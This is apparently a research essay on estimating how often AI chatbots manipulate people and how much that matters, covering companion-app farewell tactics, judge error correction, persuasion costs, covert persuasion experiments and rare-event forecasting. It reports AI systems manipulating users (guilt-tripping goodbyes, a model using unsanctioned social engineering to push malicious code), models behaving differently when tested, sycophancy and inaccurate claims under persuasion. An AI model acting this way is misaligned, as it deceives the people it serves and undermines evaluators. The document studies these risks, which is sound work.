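Evidence of unprompted manipulation is harder to collect because the evaluator has to wait for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a case by accident in the summer of 2026. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that a model working on a cyber security challenge used unsanctioned social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The incident shows that a model can turn to manipulation as a means to an unrelated goal, but a rate can't be calculated from one incident without a count of comparable tasks.

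The best field evidence that includes a rate comes from studying companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers coded the replies for six tactics, including guilt about leaving too soon, hints that the user would miss something, and language suggesting that the user could not leave without permission.

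In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200. Its true rate could still be above zero, since an app with a true rate of 1.5% would produce none in 200 replies about one time in 20, but the contrast with the other apps is large.

The users in these conversations did nothing to invite the tactics, but an app's hidden instructions or training may have encouraged its characters to cling to users. Several of the apps earn money from advertising or subscriptions, which gives their developers a reason to prolong conversations. The audit therefore measures the propensity of a whole product, and an assessor could not apply the 59% to the underlying language model in a different app.

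De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work. They randomised which tactic participants saw, which Akbulut and colleagues had not done. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. The companion then gave either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After the plain goodbye, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it gave a needier reply, claiming to exist solely for them, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

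All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the plain goodbye did, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. In about three quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers coded by hand, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. But an extra minute of chat is a small effect, and the experiment does not show that it harmed anyone. In another experiment, the tactics increased people's stated intention to stop using the app, so they could either increase or reduce use over the longer term.

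### Whether a model has a disposition

The Gemini results suggest that a propensity may be no more than a list of rates under different conditions. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to find something more stable behind such lists. They borrow from item response theory, the statistics that educational testers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the theory's standard curve, the chance of success rises steadily with ability. They argue that propensities need a different curve, because an AI model can have too much or too little of a propensity.

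Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so only a moderate attitude to risk leads to the right answer. Each task therefore has an ideal band, with a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ. If *θ* is the model's propensity and *σ* is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, then:

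P(success) = *A* × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*ₗ)) × *σ*(*a*(*b*ᵤ − *θ*))

The first logistic term lowers the success rate when the propensity is too weak, and the second lowers it when the propensity is too strong. The parameter *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and *A* scales the curve to reach 1 in the middle of the band. In the example, the researchers set the limits at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With their adjustment for the width of the band and a base slope of 1, a model at −1 succeeds every time, a model at the upper limit succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4%.

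The researchers tested twelve models for four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without prompts that pushed them to varying degrees in either direction. This measures both each model's default level and how far prompts can move it. Most models followed the prompts closely, but a few barely responded on some propensities.

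There is modest evidence that the estimates capture something general. On six existing benchmarks, the researchers used the demands of each question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Adding propensity demands to capability demands improved predictions for benchmarks left out of the training data by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This gain was small but statistically significant. There was no significant gain on benchmarks included in the training data.

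Manipulation was not among the four propensities, and the band does not suit it well. If manipulation always carries process harm, a model cannot use too little of it, so the band needs no lower limit. Letting *b*ₗ go to minus infinity removes that limit, because the first term then approaches 1 and predicted success only falls as the propensity grows. A more basic problem is that the formula predicts task success, which manipulation can increase while harming the person the model talks to.

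A band is a better fit for persuasion in general. A model that never urges anyone to do anything would fail a user with chest pain who needs to be told to call an ambulance, and training a model to avoid appeals to fear may lead it to play down real dangers. Evaluators can detect such failures by scoring too much and too little persuasion separately. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) takes a similar approach to refusals, with an index that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

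Measuring a rate for each common combination of instructions, users and goals is safer for a risk estimate than assuming a single disposition, especially since some models behave differently when they are being tested. Suppose 95% of a model's responses go to people who want ordinary help, 4% are sent by business chatbots with something to sell, and 1% are sent where an operator has told the model to manipulate. If the three rates from Akbulut and colleagues applied, tactics would appear in about 2.5% of all responses. If the shares shifted to 80%, 15% and 5%, the figure would rise to 4.4% without any change in the model. The shares are invented, and the 1.9% rate for ordinary help comes from simulated users, so the example shows only how much the average depends on the mix.

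### Responses, conversations and users

Akbulut and colleagues count tactics per response, but someone who wants to know how many people encounter manipulation needs a rate per conversation or per user. If each response has the same chance *p* of containing a tactic, independently of the others, the share of conversations with at least one tactic in *n* responses is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With five responses per conversation, the minimum in the experiments, a rate of 8.8% per response becomes 1 − 0.912⁵, or 37%, per conversation. A rate of 30.3% becomes 84%. The gap between the two conditions therefore looks smaller per conversation (a factor of 2.3) than per response (a factor of 3.4), although the transcripts are the same.

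Independence is unlikely, however, because some topics and users probably provoke more tactics than others, and a model that has appealed to guilt once may do so again. Such clustering concentrates the tactics in fewer conversations. If a fifth of conversations had a rate of 44% per response and the rest had none, the average would still be 8.8%, but only 19% of conversations would contain a tactic. In the extreme case, where either every response in a conversation contains a tactic or none does, only 8.8% of conversations would contain one. If the model instead never used a tactic more than once per conversation, 44% of conversations would contain one. The published rate alone is therefore compatible with any share of conversations from 8.8% to 44%.

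The same problem arises when converting a rate per conversation into a rate per user. Suppose each person has ten conversations and 37% of all conversations contain a tactic. If tactics occur independently across conversations, 99% of users encounter at least one, but if the same people encounter them every time, only 37% do. Determining which figure is closer to the truth requires the original logs, with the responses grouped by conversation and user.

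The rate for companion apps is also 37%, but it is a share of replies to farewells. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three other chat datasets. If farewells were as common on the five apps, about 4% to 9% of their conversations would contain a manipulative reply to a goodbye. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, with rates above 50% among some of the longest, so the share with a manipulative reply could be much higher for the most engaged users. The estimate also excludes manipulation earlier in the conversation, which the audit did not measure.

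### False alarms at low rates

Converting a rate also magnifies the mistakes of the judge that produced it. The results of Akbulut and colleagues on clear examples imply that the judge catches 93.8% of manipulative responses and wrongly flags 4.6% of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 responses are manipulative, a judge with those error rates flags about 9 of the 10 and about 46 of the 990 clean ones. The observed rate is 5.5% when the true rate is 1%, and about five out of six flags are false alarms.

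The correction in the previous section reverses this arithmetic using the judge's catch rate *r* and false-alarm rate *f*. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula.

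At low rates, a small error in the estimate of *f* can badly distort the corrected rate. If the evaluators in the example estimated the false-alarm rate at 3.6%, they would put the true rate at 2.1%. If they estimated it at 5.6%, the corrected rate would be slightly negative, which is impossible. The same errors would move the corrected rate for explicit steering only between about 28% and 30%. A judge accurate enough to measure compliance may therefore be nearly useless for measuring rare, unprompted manipulation.

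An error in *f* distorts the corrected rate more when the judge is weak, because the effect is roughly proportional to 1 / (*r* − *f*). If a judge catches 70% of manipulative responses and flags 50% of clean ones, each percentage point of error in *f* shifts a low rate by about five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can itself create a difference between models if the judge makes different errors on each model's writing and the evaluators use the same *r* and *f* for both.

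Evaluators should also correct the per-response rate for the judge's errors before converting it to a per-conversation rate. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one response in 21% of five-response conversations that contained no manipulation. For non-explicit steering, the corrected rates of about 5% and 7.5% per response lower the estimated share of conversations with at least one instance from 37% to between 21% and 32%, even before allowing for clustering.

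All of this assumes that each response has a correct label. On a small sample of difficult cases, Akbulut and colleagues found that experts' agreement was 0.15 with the language model judge and −0.05 with lay raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rate for borderline tactics therefore depends heavily on whose definition the evaluators adopt, and better estimates of *r* and *f* would not change that.

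## From the number of users to actual exposure

The number of people who use a chatbot, its reach, is only an upper limit on how many it could manipulate in conversation. To estimate exposure, people's actual contact with manipulative behaviour, an assessor also needs to know the opportunity for manipulation. This is the number of conversations in which manipulation could matter, such as when the user is deciding how to vote or whether to leave a partner.

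Reach is the easiest of these to find out. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives the company's target as a billion weekly users of ChatGPT. A count of users doesn't measure how much each of them talks to the chatbot. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first, so exposure could grow even if the number of users stayed the same.

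Opportunities are much scarcer, at least in politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 5.75% of the conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that Americans get political information from Claude rather than recommendations. The estimate could vary by a factor of more than 500, depending on which share an assessor treats as the opportunity to steer votes.

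A chatbot can also bring up a subject that the user did not. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The opportunity for manipulation therefore depends partly on the operator, though users can easily notice when a chatbot brings up politics unprompted.

Laboratory studies don't measure what share of the public would ever have a persuasive conversation with an AI, because participants have to do whatever the study assigns them. The risk differences from Akbulut and colleagues, for example, describe what happens once such a conversation takes place. Recruiting more participants would not show how many people would have one outside the study.

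*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that exposure usually matters more than persuasiveness because it varies more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If the same is true of chatbots, a risk estimate that relies on a guess about exposure is mostly a guess, even if efficacy was measured carefully.

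### The cost of persuading one voter

Political scientists divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues applied this division to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They measured acceptance in two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total, then worked out what a campaign would have to pay to get people to talk to the chatbot.

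In the first experiment, in December 2024, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' access to college aid, the chatbot raised support by 0.363 points relative to the unrelated video, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. It made no difference whether the chatbot said it was an AI or posed as a teacher from Texas.

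The second experiment, in March 2025, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three policy issues. The chatbot raised support for its side by 20 percentage points on tuition, 12.5 on the minimum wage and 6 on transgender people's use of restrooms. The advertisements raised it by 19, 10 and 10 points. Among people exposed to one or the other, a conversation was therefore about as persuasive as a short video.

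Both models are now old, and their successors may be more persuasive. In a pilot by Velez and colleagues, a single conversation about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The pilot used a different issue and scale, so its results do not show how much of the effect comes from better models.

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of one persuaded voter by dividing the cost of one contact by the probability that the contact has a lasting effect. For chatbots, they set that probability at 5%, roughly the average effect on the three survey questions after five weeks. To recruit people, they ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting them to chat, then ran more advertisements offering $1 for a conversation. They also priced conversations with paid participants on Prolific, an online survey panel.

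| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat through an unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The $3.68, for example, is the $199.74 spent on advertisements divided by the 55 conversations they produced, plus about $0.05 per conversation to run the model. Dividing $3.68 by 0.05 gives about $74.

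The chatbot looks cheaper than the video advertisement only because the researchers discounted the advertisement's effect and not the chatbot's. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's laboratory effect would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which reduced the advertisement's lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05. They assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. If both kept 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot about $340 to $530.

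Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a bounding exercise and acknowledge that it may overstate the chatbot's effect, because conversations with people recruited through Meta differed from those on Prolific. In 59% of the conversations from the paid Meta advertisement, the user said nothing. They also count someone as a "persuaded voter" for supporting a policy in a survey, which is a weaker result than a changed vote.

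The estimates of scale are more robust than the cost estimates. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people, even if the full laboratory effect held. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. In early 2025, the difficulty of getting people to talk to the chatbot limited a campaign far more than the quality of its arguments did.

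### Eight weeks of ordinary use

A company that runs a popular chatbot does not need to buy conversations, so the cost of $48 to $74 would not apply to it. Velez and colleagues tested this case. They built a chatbot platform using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their views on universal basic income for the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026. When a conversation touched on jobs, money or a similar subject, it was supposed to add one or two sentences on the policy, at most once per conversation.

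The researchers expected nearly everyone in this group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only about a third had. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the platform, and the share reached 60% by the end. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations. Exposure in ordinary life might be lower still, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue that comes up easily.

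The hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The hidden instruction changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21. An assessor who applied the effect of the open conversation to a million users would predict 210,000 changed opinions. The effect of the hidden instruction during ordinary use implies about 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

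The lack of contact explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had been as effective as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the measured effect. The contact was also weaker. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. A laboratory efficacy figure therefore applies only to people whose exposure is similarly intense, and a count of everyone exposed does not show how many people meet that condition.

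The experiment tested covert argument, not manipulative tactics such as guilt or false urgency, and the instruction was deliberately mild. A company could use a stronger instruction, but at some risk to its business. Even with the mild instruction, participants rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### Rates in real conversations

When nobody has told a chatbot what to promote, researchers have to search ordinary conversations for signs of harmful influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 for such signs. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

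The researchers looked for disempowerment, which is broader than manipulation. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, they mainly measured the potential for each of these effects. A conversation has reality distortion potential if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion. It has the potential to distort value judgements or actions if the user hands moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI.

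The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. In validation tests, the first step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, and more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate rating from a human and a severe one from the model count as agreement.

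Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of the conversations, which lowers Claude's overall rate, so an assessor should not apply that rate to a companion app.

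A conversation with disempowerment potential may not have changed the user's beliefs or actions. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient's access to medicine and understanding of an illness, which the doctor could misuse but usually does not. To find actual disempowerment, they looked at conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment and searched for signs such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users wrote that "it wasn't me" after sending messages the AI had drafted.

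The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people may not notice the harm or may not return to the chat to mention it. Most users with distorted beliefs continued to hold them. But false alarms would inflate the figures, and at rates this low they could account for a good part of the total. There is also no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these people would have reached the same beliefs or decisions without the chatbot.

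Neither set of figures measures how often the AI used manipulative tactics. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, the user sought validation, the AI gave it, and the user built on it. That can be harmful even if the AI never tries to guilt, frighten or rush the person. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received more positive ratings from users than average, so an operator who relied on complaints would miss many of them.

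### The arithmetic of scale

If an event has probability *p* in each conversation, the expected number of events in *n* conversations is *np*. By this calculation, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. A billion conversations would contain about 760,000. ChatGPT probably produces a billion conversations within days. Panto, a software vendor, cites a count of 18 billion messages a week in July 2025 from an OpenAI paper. If conversations averaged ten of those messages (an invented figure), ChatGPT would reach a billion conversations in about four days.

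For rarer and more serious events, people may care more about whether the event happens at all. If conversations are independent, the earlier formula for responses within a conversation also gives the chance of at least one event in *n* conversations:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is one in a billion and there are a billion conversations. The expected number of events is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. The average is still 1 because the chance of two or more events offsets the 37% chance of none. If *p* is ten times higher, the expected number is 10 and the chance of at least one event is about 99.995%. If *p* is ten times lower, the expected number is 0.1 and that chance is about 9.5%.

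In the last case, *np* nearly equals the chance of at least one event, so it is a convenient approximation. It fails once *np* gets close to 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to a million queries with a failure rate of one in a million and get a probability of 1, but the correct figure is again 63%. For common events, the probability is of little use. Severe reality distortion potential is almost certain to appear somewhere in 10,000 conversations, so only the expected number of events helps to compare systems.

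The chance of at least one event depends on whether events are independent, but the expected number does not, as long as *p* is the average rate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model update introduces a flaw that causes manipulation in one conversation in ten million, and otherwise the model never manipulates. The average rate is still one in a billion, and the expected number in a billion conversations is still 1. But the chance of at least one event is only about 1%, because there are either no events or about a hundred. Flaws of this kind are plausible because everyone who uses a given version talks to the same model.

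Estimating *p* is harder. If evaluators run 1,000 test conversations and see no manipulation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3 million manipulative conversations in a billion, by the same one-in-20 standard used for the companion app Flourish. To rule out a rate above one in a billion with the same confidence, they would have to run about 3 billion tests without seeing any manipulation.

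### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, reduce the number of tests by getting more information from each query. A language model can answer the same query in many ways, so a query that usually produces a harmless answer may produce a harmful one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. The researchers estimate this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for every test query and examine how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

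Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) rises linearly with log *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* shrinks −log *Q*(*n*) by a constant factor. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The negative logarithm of the probability has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the probability rises to about 1 in 180 for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about 1 in 50 for the most dangerous in 100,000. So even if no query in a test had a probability above 1 in 1,000, we would predict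 that some queries after release would have a much higher one.

To forecast whether the behaviour will occur at all, the researchers replace the single rate *p* with a separate probability *pᵢ* for each query:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

They tested their method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the results of up to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. With 1,000 test queries, the forecast of the chance that the behaviour occurs at all was off by a factor of about 20 on average.

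Those errors are for forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion conversations would take six, and no one can check that the line stays straight that far out without deployment data. The method also assumes that test queries have the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past conversations or a small trial release, but note that people may use a new model in new ways and that attackers adapt. Testing on the wrong mix of queries could matter more than an error in the line.

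Measuring the chance of a harmful answer directly would have required too many samples, so in most of their experiments the researchers used the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular instruction for making chlorine gas. This left out every other wording of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues address this with importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, collect answers from it, and have a judge mark the harmful ones. They then weight each harmful answer by how probable it is in the original model relative to the unsafe one.

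For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less probable in the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then (100 / 500) / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, an evaluator would most likely see no harmful answers. In tests on five small open-weight models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching results.

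The same experiments give reason to doubt any estimate based on a single wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful queries without trying to make them more effective. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million when the question asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when it asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". An evaluator who tested only the original wording would have underestimated the chance of a harmful answer to the rephrased question by a factor of about 200,000.

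Estimates over many wordings worked better. The researchers used 30% of the rephrased queries to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the queries at random, so most queries in the larger set probably had near-duplicates in the smaller one. Predicting the worst results for queries on a new subject would be a harder test.

Neither method has a track record on manipulation. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of flattery and invented facts, but only for single answers from models that do not reason before replying. Manipulation often develops over several exchanges, and what the model writes next depends on how the person reacts. Angell and colleagues propose using a simulated user to extend the method to longer conversations. But in experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with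 simulated users as with real people, so the forecast could be off by more than a factor of two before any extrapolation.

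## Whether more manipulation produces more effect

An assessor who multiplies a tactic rate by a number of users assumes that every tactic does the same harm, whether it is the first a person encounters or the fiftieth. Researchers must define a dose of manipulation before they can test that assumption with a dose-response curve.

### What could count as a dose

If manipulation is measured in a good unit, two conversations with the same dose should have about the same effect on similar people, whichever model they talked to. Lead doses are comparable in this way. A milligram of lead is the same whichever pipe it came from, so an assessor can apply a dose-response curve from one study to people exposed elsewhere.

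The number of tactics is the easiest candidate to measure, but it probably fails this test. Akbulut and colleagues found that some tactics went with more belief change and others with less, so five appeals to guilt may not have the same effect as five attempts to malign a group. The effects of different techniques also don't simply add together. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge people in the UK to sign real petitions, using strategies such as stirring emotions, warning of later regret and building up from small commitments. The best single strategy, getting people to plan how they would act, raised signing by 21.2 percentage points over a neutral conversation, while a prompt that let the model combine all seven strategies raised it by 23.7.

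Intensity could be a better measure than number, but it is hard to grade, and the same instruction can change two models' persuasiveness by different amounts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models either a plain instruction to persuade or a longer one to argue with facts and evidence. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect on support for a policy was 18.5 percentage points with the plain instruction and 19.2 with the longer one. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. "Explicit steering" may therefore give users of two companies' models quite different doses of manipulation.

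Conversation length is easy to measure, but it includes small talk as well as argument. Counting sessions gives the twentieth conversation the same weight as the first. It also matters whether researchers measure the effect after each message or over a person's whole history. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found no link between a personality trait in a given chatbot message and how people rated that message. People who had received a larger share of such messages did give better ratings overall, but the shares ranged only from 40% to 57%.

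### A trial with five doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran the closest thing to a dose-response trial of a chatbot. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and shows of interest. Relationship-seeking is not the same as manipulation, because a chatbot can be warm without bypassing anyone's reasoning, although one that claims lived experience misrepresents what it is.

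The researchers set the dose with a steering vector, a set of numbers they trained and then added to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, while it wrote. Adding the vector made replies warmer, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. A multiplier, *λ*, controlled the amount, and the trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose roughly linearly with the multiplier *λ*, and its replies remained coherent. The dose was also hard for users to change. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models given their persona through a prompt shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

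A *λ* of 0.5 has no direct meaning for another model, so the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale. The median model from 2025 matched a *λ* of about 0.28. There is no such common scale for doses of manipulation.

In the main experiment, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a value of *λ* and either personal topics or policy debates. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

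People found the chatbot most engaging and likeable at the moderate dose (*λ* = 0.5) and less so at 1. Attachment, which the researchers measured with questions such as whether people felt sad when the week's conversations ended, also peaked at the moderate dose. The study tested only 0, 0.5 and 1 in this range, so the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The paper's main comparison averages the two positive doses and sets them against the two negative ones, so it understates the effect of the moderate dose.

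Some effects shrank over time and others grew. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on.

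At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or skip the goodbye and finish sooner for the same pay. After four weeks, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. The moderate dose produced the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also produced many, so the average difference between warm and cold versions was not significant.

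Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People felt slightly better just after talking to one, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

The result closest to a measure of harm is that 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but miss it more, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a risk difference of about 4.3 percentage points. But the classification depends on whether two trends point up or down, which is far weaker evidence than a diagnosis, and the comparison is with a cold chatbot rather than with no chatbot.

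People in the four-week group whose chatbot was relationship-seeking also became more interested in AI companionship, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. The single-session group showed no significant effect. The number of sessions may explain this difference, but so may the timing of the questions. The researchers questioned the four-week group right after their last conversation and the single-session group a month after theirs, when the effect of one session may have faded. They also recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to them.

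Belief that AI systems are actually conscious rose linearly with the dose instead of peaking in the middle. In benchmark tests over a wider range of doses, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 37% at a *λ* of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. A developer who raised the dose past the peak would therefore get a chatbot that was less appealing but even more sycophantic. Participants also did tasks that measured the chatbot's influence on their moral judgements and donations, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

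### Factual claims as a dose

For political persuasion, the best-studied possible measure of dose is information density, the number of checkable factual claims the model makes in a conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts, then used GPT-4o to count the claims. GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

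A prompt to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a prompt simply to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on storytelling, moral values or careful listening moved opinions less. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims, so other things that the prompts changed may explain part of this association.

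Stronger persuasion came with less accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would raise the average effect from 9.4 points to 15.9, the number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%. These figures imply an increase from about one inaccurate claim per conversation to nearly seven.

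The false claims may be a by-product of the effort to persuade rather than the reason the model persuades people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than it was with the ordinary information prompt. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

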